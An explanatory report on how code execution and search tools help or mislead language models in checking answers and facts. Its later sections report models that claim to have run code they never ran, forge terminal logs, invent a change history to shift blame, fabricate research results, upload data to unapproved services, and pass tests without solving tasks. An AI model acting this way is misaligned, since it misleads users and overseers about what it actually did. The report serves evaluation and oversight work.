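Researchers are still cautious about the tests themselves. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, describes producing correct expected outputs as a central unsolved problem. Charoosaei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which tests detected 25 percent of faults, but only about 14 percent when the model had written them from faulty code. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses a similar kind of agreement to CodeT's, but to discard invalid tests rather than to select programs.

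Writing more tests does not necessarily help on larger tasks. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave four models 500 real software issues, with prompts that either encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of issues solved changed by 0 to 13 per model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In a wider comparison, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4 percent of the issues and solved 71.8 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent.

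This may be because the agents often used the test files to explore the software rather than to check an answer. The files contained more statements that printed values than statements that compared a value with an expected result. The agents could also run code and existing tests under every prompt, so the experiment measured the value of new test files, not of checking in general.

### When programs share a mistake

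Suppose five programs are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on about 1 task in 3,000 (0.2⁵, or 0.00032). If their errors all come from the same misreading of the task, all five are wrong 20 percent of the time, and adding more programs does not reduce that rate.

Real programs fall somewhere in between, but even a small shared risk can cause most of the cases in which every program is wrong. Suppose that all five programs fail on 5 percent of tasks because of a shared misreading, and that each errs independently on 15.8 percent of the remaining tasks, which keeps the overall error rate at 20 percent. The probability that all five are wrong is then about 5 percent, almost all of it from the shared misreadings, compared with about 0.03 percent if all errors were independent.

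The confidence formula for a code check leads to the same conclusion when unanimous agreement counts as a pass. If wrong programs always produce the same wrong output, agreement among five programs raises confidence from 80 percent to 99.9 percent when errors are independent, but only to 89 percent in the mixed case. When every error is shared, confidence stays at 80 percent.

Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much a majority vote among generated programs would improve reliability if the programs' errors were independent, then compared that with the actual improvement. Five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44 percent of the gain expected from independent errors, and five from a single model achieved 24 percent. Varying the prompt made little difference. The strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that the better of the two reached alone.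 The study left out the largest models, but its tasks had clear descriptions and one right output, which should have favored independence.

A single geometric mistake caused many of the shared failures in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. The specification asked whether three points could fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs, in all three programming languages, calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if one angle of the triangle is wider than 90 degrees, a smaller circle contains the points, with the longest side as its diameter. Voting among three programs helped most with the worst results. The worst single program failed on 10,469 of a million inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419.

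Shared errors also occur outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of questions and 42 percent on another. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

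*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found much less overlap between models. When a model from Alibaba's Qwen family gave the same wrong answer to a question in all 16 attempts, a larger Llama model from Meta consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. The difference from the legal study is smaller than it looks, because the 9.6 percent figure includes questions the second model got right, whereas the 87 percent covers only models that were wrong, and a multiple-choice question offers few wrong answers. The results suggest that a different model is a useful check on a confident one. A larger version of the same model may be less useful, because larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts but no fewer of these repeated errors.

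### What this implies for parallel agents

xAI has not published how often Grok 4 Heavy's parallel agents make the same mistake, so any conclusion about them is an inference from experiments on other models. Agreement among copies of one model is probably weaker evidence than the number of copies suggests. Giving each agent a Python tool wouldn't correct a shared misreading. Four agents that treat flagstones like gravel can write four different programs that all return 3.

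Disagreement between programs is more dependable evidence than agreement. If a task has only one right output, two programs that return different outputs can't both be right. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) prove that the probability of two programs from one model disagreeing is at most twice the probability that a single program from that model is wrong. If pairs disagree 30 percent of the time, the error rate is at least 15 percent. A disagreement rate of zero doesn't show that the programs are correct, since they can agree on a wrong output.

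Across 16 models, disagreement among the outputs of ten programs identified 69 percent of the tasks with errors on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and 66 percent on HumanEval, with no false alarms. Generating 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by only 8 percentage points.

Parallel agents probably help most when they reach different answers and have an outside way to check which is right, such as an example in the task or a condition they can test directly.

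## Which factual claims a program can check

Python on its own can redo a calculation but can't look up someone's birthday. A system that checks facts therefore has to send each claim to a tool that can reach the relevant evidence, and its verdict can be no more reliable than that evidence.

### FacTool's match between claims and tools

*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that checks four kinds of claim in five steps. A language model extracts the claims from a response and writes queries for each one. The system then runs the queries in a suitable tool, collects the results as evidence and labels each claim true or false.

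In a mathematical solution, each arithmetic operation is a claim, which the system checks with a line of Python such as `print(round(30/3, 7) == 10)`. In a literature review, each citation is a claim, and the system compares its title, year and authors with the entry in Google Scholar. For a general fact, the model writes two web searches and judges the claim against the results. For generated code, the model writes three test inputs and three alternative solutions, and the system uses the most common output among those solutions as the expected result.

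The researchers applied FacTool to ChatGPT's responses and compared it with a model that checked the same claims without tools. The table gives the results when GPT-4 did the checking, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Claim | Tool | True claims accepted, with tool | False claims accepted, with tool | False claims accepted, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Python | 98% | 0 of 38 | 13 of 38 |
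| Citation | Google Scholar | 91% | 0 of 153 | 96 of about 150 |
| General fact | Web search | 85% | 11 of 56 | 22 of 56 |
| Generated code | Python tests | 95% | 12 of 53 | 33 of 53 |

GPT-4 is long out of date, but the differences between the rows still make sense. Without a tool, it accepted nearly two-thirds of the false citations, probably because an invented title can look just like a real one. With Google Scholar, it caught all of them. Web search only halved the number of false facts it accepted, since the model still has to interpret the results. For example, GPT-4 misjudged the claim "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn" even though the search had returned enough evidence to settle it.

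The weaker ChatGPT was slightly less accurate on general facts with search (74.3 percent) than without it (75.5 percent). In one case, it answered that the modern fortune cookie was not invented in the United States, but cited as support a man who had created the cookies in San Francisco.

Despite its perfect score for false calculations, FacTool passed 20 of the 53 wrong solutions, because it accepted any solution whose calculations were all correct. In one problem, the task was to find the price of 5,364,765 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 percent of that price. ChatGPT ignored the discount and multiplied the number of glasses by 5. The multiplication was correct, so it passed the Python check, but the answer was more than $5 million too high.

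A Python check can also reject a reasonable answer. FacTool marked 60,444,034 / 12 = 5,037,002.83 as false because the solution rounded to two decimal places and the check compared seven.

### Three claims through the same procedure

Suppose a chatbot states that a deposit of $2,000 at 3 percent a year, compounded annually, earns $300 in interest over five years. The claim is already precise, and the query is short:

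```python
interest = 2000 * 1.03**5 - 2000
print(round(interest, 2) == 300)   # 318.55 == 300: False
```

The claim is false because $300 is the simple interest. The statement contains the deposit, the rate, the term and the compounding rule, so the program needs no other evidence. To check whether a particular bank pays 3 percent, the model would need the bank's published rates.

Next, a user supplies a table showing how many days late each of eight deliveries arrived, and the chatbot reports that four were late.

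```python
days_late = [0, 2, 1, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0]
print(sum(d > 0 for d in days_late) == 4)   # 4 == 4: True
```

A program that counts the late deliveries in a table can check a claim only against what the table contains. If a clerk entered 0 for a delivery that came a day late, the program will count four late deliveries when there were five, and it will confirm a false claim. Finding that error would require comparing the table with another record, such as the signed receipts.

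The program also has to read the table correctly. *CRAFTQA* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes Python to retrieve, count and add up table entries. The system checks that the code is valid and requests a new version if it isn't, but valid code can still count the wrong column. The paper also tests an older method in which the model writes one program for the whole question. With that method, GPT-4o correctly answered only 51.0 percent of a benchmark's fact-checking questions about tables.

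The last claim is a date of birth. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, a program can confirm that all three are real dates and that at most one is right. It can't find the correct one, because a birthday can't be worked out from other facts about a person. Without a source, the model can only supply the expected result from its training. If it answers July 3 and also writes July 3 into the program as the expected result, the comparison returns True even though the date is wrong.

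Models get birthdays wrong because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that a model has to memorize such facts one by one. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, they expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Letter counts follow a rule, so a program can compute them. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 output two or three as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while `"DEEPSEEK".count("D")` returns 1.

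Once a reliable source has supplied a person's date of birth, a program can, for example, calculate their age on a given day or detect that a biography has them graduating before they were born. The program still depends on the source for the date itself.

If there is no source to check against, the model can still look for signs that its answer is unreliable. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to answer a question, generate and answer a related one, and then answer the original again. If the two answers to the original question conflict, the model abstains. On a set of trivia questions, this reduced the wrong answers of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 22.0 to 9.7 percent, while its right answers fell only from 77.0 to 74.3 percent. The method needs neither code nor search, but it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a wrong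 date.

### Whether tools reduce factual errors

The right tool helps only if the model uses it properly. In *Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates*, Barkley and van der Merwe (2024) found that a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, did worse when they gave it a Python interpreter, Wikipedia and a web search engine and let it decide which to use. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination.

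| Questions | Right without tools | Right with all three tools |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 83.5% | 60.2% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 67.7% | 60.2% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 67.0% | 61.9% |

The largest loss was on word problems, where Python should have helped most. The model often seemed not to understand the tools. When asked which seaweed people farm for alginates, it tried to load Wikipedia through the Python interpreter and got an error. It then replied that "after searching online" it had found the answer, kelp, although it had not searched.

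When the researchers ran the search themselves and put the results into the prompt, a closely related model's accuracy on the trivia questions rose from 60.4 to 67.5 percent. The harm therefore seems to have come from having the model run the tools itself.

These results are a poor guide to current systems. Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even in 2024, and Barkley and van der Merwe warned then that a more powerful model might behave differently. They ran each test only three times and did not calculate statistical significance, although a 23-point drop across 1,000 word problems is far too large to be due to chance. For a system like Grok 4 Heavy, the study shows little more than that a tool can do harm if the model uses it badly.

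Newer models still make some of these mistakes. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) calls them "tool hallucination", a term that covers inventing a tool, giving it the wrong inputs and misreading its output. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two models chose the wrong tool in 19 to 23 percent of cases under the original setup, and in 48 to 50 percent after the researchers renamed the tools. False claims like the one about kelp have become rarer, at least in OpenAI's models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tool, its older o3 model gave deceptive responses 61 percent of the time, and gpt-5-thinking 11 percent.

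#### The same model with and without search

OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking on questions that call for long factual answers, with browsing on and off. Another model split each answer into claims and looked them up online. According to the charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, browsing lowered the share of false claims from 3.7 to 1.0 percent in biographies and from 1.1 to 0.7 percent in explanations of general concepts. One would expect a larger drop for biographies, because they contain many dates and places that a model has to recall or look up.

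Search helps even more with short questions about obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a set of such questions, gpt-5-thinking got 55 percent right and 40 percent wrong without the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) puts its accuracy with search at 95.1 percent. The two figures come from separate reports, but differences in procedure are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

Fan and colleagues regard SimpleQA as nearly solved for models that can search, so they wrote a harder test. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more turns of conversation. The model must cite sources for its factual claims. A second model then reads the sources, in full where necessary, and marks a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, where citations are rare, the test instead counts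 responses that contain an invented package, function or argument. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
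| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Two of the eight rates rose slightly, but both increases could be due to chance.

On the research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited missing or wrong sources from 28.1 to 6.4 percent. Most of the remaining errors were claims that went beyond what the cited source supported. These still made up 51.6 percent of its claims, down from 73.8 percent, partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

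A program like FacTool's citation check would have caught most of the missing sources but none of the unsupported claims, because deciding whether a paper supports a claim requires reading the paper. The judging model in this test was also imperfect, agreeing with two human annotators on 87.9 percent of its decisions about content in a sample of about 120 claims.

These comparisons from 2025 and 2026 all varied whether the model could search, and none varied whether it could run code. They measure how much having a source helps. Neither they nor Grok's published factuality scores show how much a program would add once the model has found a source.

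### Statements about code

Programmers often ask models to recommend packages, which are ready-made pieces of software installed from a public registry. Some of the recommended packages don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined about 40,000 responses from each of five recent models and found that between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages mentioned were invented, depending on the model. The lowest rate is almost the same as the best model's rate in a 2024 study.

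Whether a software package is in a registry is a yes-or-no question, so a program can check it if it can reach the registry. In a sandbox without network access, the program can only check whether the package is already installed, and a package that isn't installed there may still exist. Finding the name in the registry doesn't show that the package does what the model says, just as finding a paper doesn't show that it supports the sentence citing it.

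A claim about what code does can be harder to check than a claim that a package exists. Tests would have to try every input to confirm that two programs always behave alike. A logical proof can cover all inputs at once, but it requires a formal version of the claim. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues had a model produce the formal version from its own explanation.

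The model reads the code and explains its answer in words. It then translates the explanation into simple facts, such as "variable c is used on line 5" or "the value of a on line 1 reaches line 3." A logic engine applies fixed rules to these facts to check whether they support the conclusion.

#### Errors caught and correct answers rejected

Sistla and colleagues tested this by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the two code fragments in each of 20 pairs were equivalent.

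| Model's answer | Accepted by the logical check | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right (12) | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong (8) | 2 | 6 |

The check rejected six of the eight wrong answers and three of the twelve correct ones. Of the 11 answers that passed, 9 were correct, which raised the share of correct answers from 60 to 82 percent.

In one error the engine caught, the model had labeled two code fragments equivalent although their loops tested the same two conditions in opposite order. One loop checked that a position was inside a piece of text before reading the character there. The other read the character first, which can access memory outside the text. The model had listed which steps depended on which, and the engine detected that these dependencies differed between the fragments.

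In another case, the model's answer treated two functions named `has_value` and `IsEmpty` as exact opposites because programmers usually write them that way, but these two weren't. The engine rejected the answer because it treats functions with different names as different unless the facts establish otherwise. The same caution led the check to reject three correct answers, all about fragments that were equivalent. In one of them, a chain of "if" statements replaced a "switch" statement that did the same thing, and the vocabulary of facts was too limited to express the connection.

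The figures depend heavily on the choice of examples. For 15 of the 20 pairs, the researchers chose code that their vocabulary could describe fully, and the check gave the right verdict on all 15. It was wrong on the other five, rejecting three correct answers and accepting two wrong ones. Its accuracy on ordinary code would depend on how much of that code the vocabulary can describe, which 20 examples can't show.

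The researchers also examined explanations of 20 real bugs at Google in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained each bug five times, and human reviewers judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The check confirmed only 18 of the 88, mostly because the model left out facts when it translated its explanation. Repeating the translation five times and combining the facts raised the number to 36. None of the 12 invalid explanations passed, so passing was strong evidence that an explanation was valid. Failing was very weak evidence that an explanation was invalid, because most of the valid ones failed too.

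#### Where the facts come from

Sistla and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their method. It establishes that the conclusion follows from the model's facts, but a sound check would also establish that those facts match the code. The model writes the facts itself, and the logic engine doesn't verify them, much as the program that counted late deliveries didn't verify the table.

In a small example from the paper, a program sets the variable d to 2 and passes it to a function that should receive only zeros. The engine reports the violation if the model records d as nonzero, but misses it if the model mistakenly records d as zero. Sistla and colleagues suggest using a conventional code-analysis tool to extract the facts directly from the code instead of relying on the model, but they leave that for later work.

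## When a code check misleads

A program can run correctly on correct data and still lead a model to an unsupported conclusion if the model takes the output as proof of more than the program tested. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) call this tool-induced myopia, in which a model with a code tool narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. A model can also mislead by reporting the result of a program it did not run.

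### Program output in place of reasoning

To study the first problem, the researchers needed questions for which code helps but is not enough. They collected 3,472 competition problems, had GPT-5 judge whether Python would be useful for each one and whether it would be sufficient alone, and kept the 1,679 labeled useful but not sufficient. This should exclude questions like the AIME problem about cubes, which a few lines of Python solve. But when two of the researchers labeled a sample of 40 problems themselves, both agreed with only 76 percent of GPT-5's "useful but not sufficient" labels.

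They tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without each model's own code interpreter, and kept most of the rest for training. The models chose when to run code.

A model can reach a right answer through poor reasoning, so the researchers compared the reasoning only where the final answer was correct. They used three measures. In the first, GPT-5 read a model's two solutions in random order, scored each for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic, and preferred the one with the lower average score. The second, the miss rate, was the share of steps in a reference solution that the model left out. A solution that contains six of ten reference steps has a miss rate of 40 percent. In the third, a small model trained on about 800,000 labeled steps judged whether each step was correct.

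The table gives accuracy and the results of the head-to-head comparison, in percent.

| Model | Right answers, no tool | Right answers, with tool | Reasoning preferred, no tool | Reasoning preferred, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
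| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 | 47.6 |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the tool raised accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that GPT-5 preferred the reasoning written without it up to 41.5 percent more often. Both figures are correct, but they come from different models. The 19.3-point gain is for o4-mini, and GPT-5 slightly preferred that model's reasoning with the tool. The 41.5 percent is for GPT-4.1-mini, which gave slightly fewer right answers with the tool. It is the ratio of two win rates, 58.6 percent without the tool and 41.4 percent with it, which are 17.2 percentage points apart. For Claude Opus 4, the gap is equally large but favors the reasoning written with the tool.

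The two models whose accuracy improved most with code are the two whose reasoning GPT-5 preferred with code. No model in the table both gained a lot of accuracy and lost by a wide margin in the head-to-head comparison.

The other measures support the researchers' conclusion more consistently. The miss rate rose for all seven models, from an average of 46.2 to 48.8 percent, and step accuracy fell for six of them, from an average of 76.7 to 71.1 percent. But the miss rate also penalizes valid solutions that take a route not in the reference. The step grader seems unreliable too. It gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0 percent and the much stronger GPT-5 only 57.5 percent, and the researchers note that such graders struggle with long chains of reasoning. The evidence suggests that a code tool makes the written reasoning somewhat worse in most of these models.

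With the interpreter, solutions contained fewer algebra and arithmetic mistakes but more unjustified steps, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies.

Reasoning also tended to get worse as a model made more tool calls. The researchers found no clear connection between this decline and the length or complexity of the programs. Problem difficulty might still explain it, because a hard problem can lead a model both to run more programs and to write a weaker argument. And Claude Opus 4, which ran code on 99.8 percent of the problems, did best with the tool in the head-to-head comparison.

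To check whether the measures had found real cases of myopia, the researchers read 70 solutions that looked bad on all three measures, ten from each model. They judged that 38 of them (54.3 percent) showed myopia. Because the solutions were selected this way, the percentage is not an estimate of how often myopia occurs in general.

### Finite testing mistaken for proof

One of these problems is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The numbers 6 to 11 work, for example, because 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11.

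Gemini 2.5 Flash first found this set with algebra. It wrote a Python script that tried the possible pairings for each starting number up to some limit. The script found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave the three sets as its answer.

The answer is right, but the search does not prove it, because the script tried only some of the infinitely many starting numbers. A pattern can hold for many numbers before it fails. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole n from 0 to 39 but gives 41 × 41 when n is 40, so a program that stopped at 39 would have found no exception.

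In the problem about six integers, one inequality closes the gap. Call the smallest number n. The sum of two of the products is smallest when the pairs use the four smallest numbers and match the smallest with the largest:

n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2.

The remaining product can be at most (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. The two sides can be equal only if the first expression is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

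(n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0.

For a positive n, this means that n is at most 6. Only six starting numbers remain, and a program can try them all:

```python
from itertools import permutations
for n in range(1, 7):
    if any(a*b + c*d == e*f
           for a, b, c, d, e, f in permutations(range(n, n + 6))):
        print(n)      # 1, 2, 6
```

This short search is a complete proof only because of the inequality, without which even a search up to a million would not be enough. Gemini had come very close. One of its equations was n² − 3n − 18 = 0, the inequality above with an equals sign, but it used the equation only to find the solution n = 6.

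The same mistake occurs when a program samples values instead of counting through them. In another problem, the numbers a, b, c and d are at least 0 and add up to 4, and the task is to find the smallest value of

a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4).

With the tool, the model found the value 2/3, tried other patterns and random samples, found nothing smaller, and gave 2/3 as the minimum. Random samples can miss a small region where the value is lower. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues contrast this with the same model's solution without the tool, which used calculus and then checked the cases where a variable is zero. The shortened version they print also has a gap, because it includes only the symmetric candidate for an interior minimum.

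These conclusions were correct, but they count as hallucinations because the models did not support them. This does not harm someone who needs only the answer. An unsupported conclusion does harm when the untested cases behave differently, or when the user needs the argument itself, as with Grok 4 Heavy's Olympiad proof that worked only for finitely many cities.

### Teaching a model to treat output as a hint

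Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. For the simpler one, they added a sentence to each problem telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically.

The other remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor one kind over the other. The preferred response in each pair was a solution that GPT-4.1 had written with the added sentence. To make the rejected response, GPT-4.1 rewrote part of that solution to rely on the program's output and skip steps. Both responses contained the same results, so the training could not simply reward right answers.

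| Version of GPT-4.1 | Right answers | Steps missed | Preferred to ordinary tool use | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary tool use | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| Tool, with added sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Tool, after training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

With the added sentence, GPT-5 preferred the new solutions slightly more often than the old ones, but the model lost most of the accuracy it had gained from the tool. Training worked better, because the model then missed fewer steps than before, fewer even than the version without a tool, and GPT-5 preferred its solutions 58.2 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The gain in correct answers was six problems in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and step accuracy fell under both remedies. The researchers tested only one model, and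 nobody has published the same measurements for Grok.

### Reports of code that never ran

Some solutions don't make clear whether the model ran a relevant program. One problem from the same benchmark asks how many squares a chess king can visit on a 7 × 7 board if it starts in a corner, never moves within its own column, and never visits a square twice. o4-mini answered 43 and wrote that one could confirm a suitable path "for instance, by a backtracking computer search", but it didn't present the result of such a search.

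A short argument proves the upper limit without a search. Every move takes the king to a neighboring column, so its path alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns contain 21 squares, so the king can visit at most 22 squares in the odd columns, or 43 in total. The model's answer was correct, but the search mentioned in it gave the reader no reason to believe the number.

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research group Transluce in April 2025, describes a clearer case. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no code tool, and it repeatedly claimed to have run Python. When asked for a large prime, it gave a number that was not prime and described a program it claimed to have used to check the number. When the user pointed out the mistake, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation,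 it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

The researchers first noticed these claims in their own conversations. They then had another language model question o3 and several other OpenAI models in ways likely to draw out similar claims, and used automated analysis to find them in the transcripts. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models claimed more often than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o that they had run code. Because the researchers set out to provoke the behavior, their results are better for comparing models than for estimating how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

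Transluce proposed several explanations but did not establish which was right. Training that rewards only a correct final answer does little to reinforce responses that acknowledge the model cannot do something. A model may also agree with a user who assumes it has run a program. A model that had a code tool during much of its training may still write as if it had one when the tool is missing.

The last explanation applies only to reasoning models. OpenAI's models work through a question in hidden text, which the system removes before the next turn. The model then has no record of how it reached its answer, so it may invent a plausible account if the user asks. This would explain the elaborate excuses better than it explains the first false claim.

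Later research gives some support to the explanations based on training. *The Reasoning Trap* found that as reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning, tool hallucination rose along with its performance, even when the training tasks were math problems that involved no tools. But tool hallucination also rose after training on worked examples, and when researchers merely prompted a model to reason step by step instead of answering directly, so reinforcement learning can't be the whole cause. The remedies the researchers tried reduced these hallucinations but also made the models less useful.

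The software around a model also matters. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports how often models gave a tool result without having called any tool. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5 percent of runs for Hermes 3, a small open model. Many of these cases occurred because the software stopped before running the requested tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of its runs with that software and in 93.5 percent with an interface built for tool calls.

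Most of those tests used simulated tools, but a smaller test gave four OpenAI models real ones, including a Python interpreter. Even with these, the models answered confidently without a successful tool call in 11.6 percent of runs, compared with 13.8 percent on the same tasks with simulated tools.

### Measurements on newer models

The closest recent equivalent to Transluce's test comes from Anthropic. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, the company gave its models 500 prompts that called for a missing tool, such as code execution. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8 percent of cases, compared with 35.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0 percent for the newer Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, the latest of the three, still invented something in about 76 of the 500 responses, and the drop from Opus 4.5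 to Opus 4.6 shows that a newer model is not always more reliable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, in that it more often followed instructions to assert something false when it judged the harm to be low.

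Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for seriously objectionable behavior, such as inventing research results or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, in about 0.25 percent of coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The rate was much higher than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both figures combine several kinds of misbehavior, so neither shows how often a model reported a test that it had not run.

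These rates can't be ranked against one another because Anthropic's 500 prompts required an honest model to admit that a tool was missing, while most of OpenAI's coding tasks probably gave the model no reason to invent anything. The nearest measurement for Grok is SpaceXAI's FalseClaimBench score for Grok 4.5, and there is no published score for Grok 4.7.

A model may also call a tool, get nothing usable back, and report a result anyway. Sethi and colleagues created 1,024 tasks in which the model always called the tool and the tool never supplied the answer. With instructions like those in a commercial product, 14.1 percent of responses were dishonest, either stating a value the tool had not returned or inventing a reason for declining. The rate was 10.2 percent with neutral instructions and 24.7 percent with the standard instructions of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. None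 of the nine frameworks the researchers examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

Their explanation is that models need a named failure to report. This fits their finding that dishonest replies disappeared when the tool returned an explicit error. It also suggests that an interpreter used to check code should return a clear message when a program runs out of time or produces no output, instead of an empty result marked as successful.

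In its developer documentation, Anthropic advises people running Claude Fable 5 on long tasks to tell it to check every claim of progress against a tool result before reporting it. In the company's tests, this almost eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to produce them. But the model is still checking its own work, and the user has no independent evidence that it did the check.

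### What an execution log shows

The software that runs the model's programs keeps an execution log, which typically contains the program, the output, any error message and the time of the run. The model writes the program, but the interpreter produces the output, so inventing a result in its reply doesn't add a run to the log.

Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran the tests and all 12 passed. The user can compare that sentence with the log.

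| Execution log | What it means for the report |
|---|---|
| No run | The report has no basis |
| A run that crashed before the tests started | The tests produced no result |
| 11 tests passed and 1 failed | The report is false |
| 12 tests passed, but the agent edited the code afterward | The result applies to an older version |
| 12 tests passed on the final version | The report is true |

Code that passes its tests may still be wrong. The tests may be incomplete, and a model rewarded for passing tests may pass them without solving the task.

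The log has to come from the software, not from the model's reply. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined safety failures of coding assistants and counted 86 incidents in which an assistant claimed to have acted or investigated without evidence that it had. In another 53, the assistant forged evidence, such as terminal logs. One agent caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes that shifted the blame. These counts cover only known incidents, so they don't show how common the behavior is, but they show that text formatted like terminal output isn't proof by itself.

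People who see only the final answer can easily miss an invented result. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, three people marked agents' answers as right or wrong using short descriptions of the tasks. A program checked the same answers against the logs and the outputs that the correct tool calls would have returned. The program and the human majority disagreed on 18 of 85 answers. On review, the correct outputs supported the program in 16 of these cases, and the other two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

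A misleading check can greatly inflate a model's score. A simple text comparison rated 63.4 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers correct because they contained words from the task description, but the check against the logs accepted only 5.6 percent. The model had run no tool in 94 percent of those tasks.

A log is also useful when the run was real but used the wrong input. The same study secretly changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester. Across seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. Among runs in which no call produced an error message, it rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. It was rare for an agent to notice that the output was for the wrong input and repeat the call. A user who checks the log only for a successful run would miss this too, so the inputs are worth comparing with the original question.

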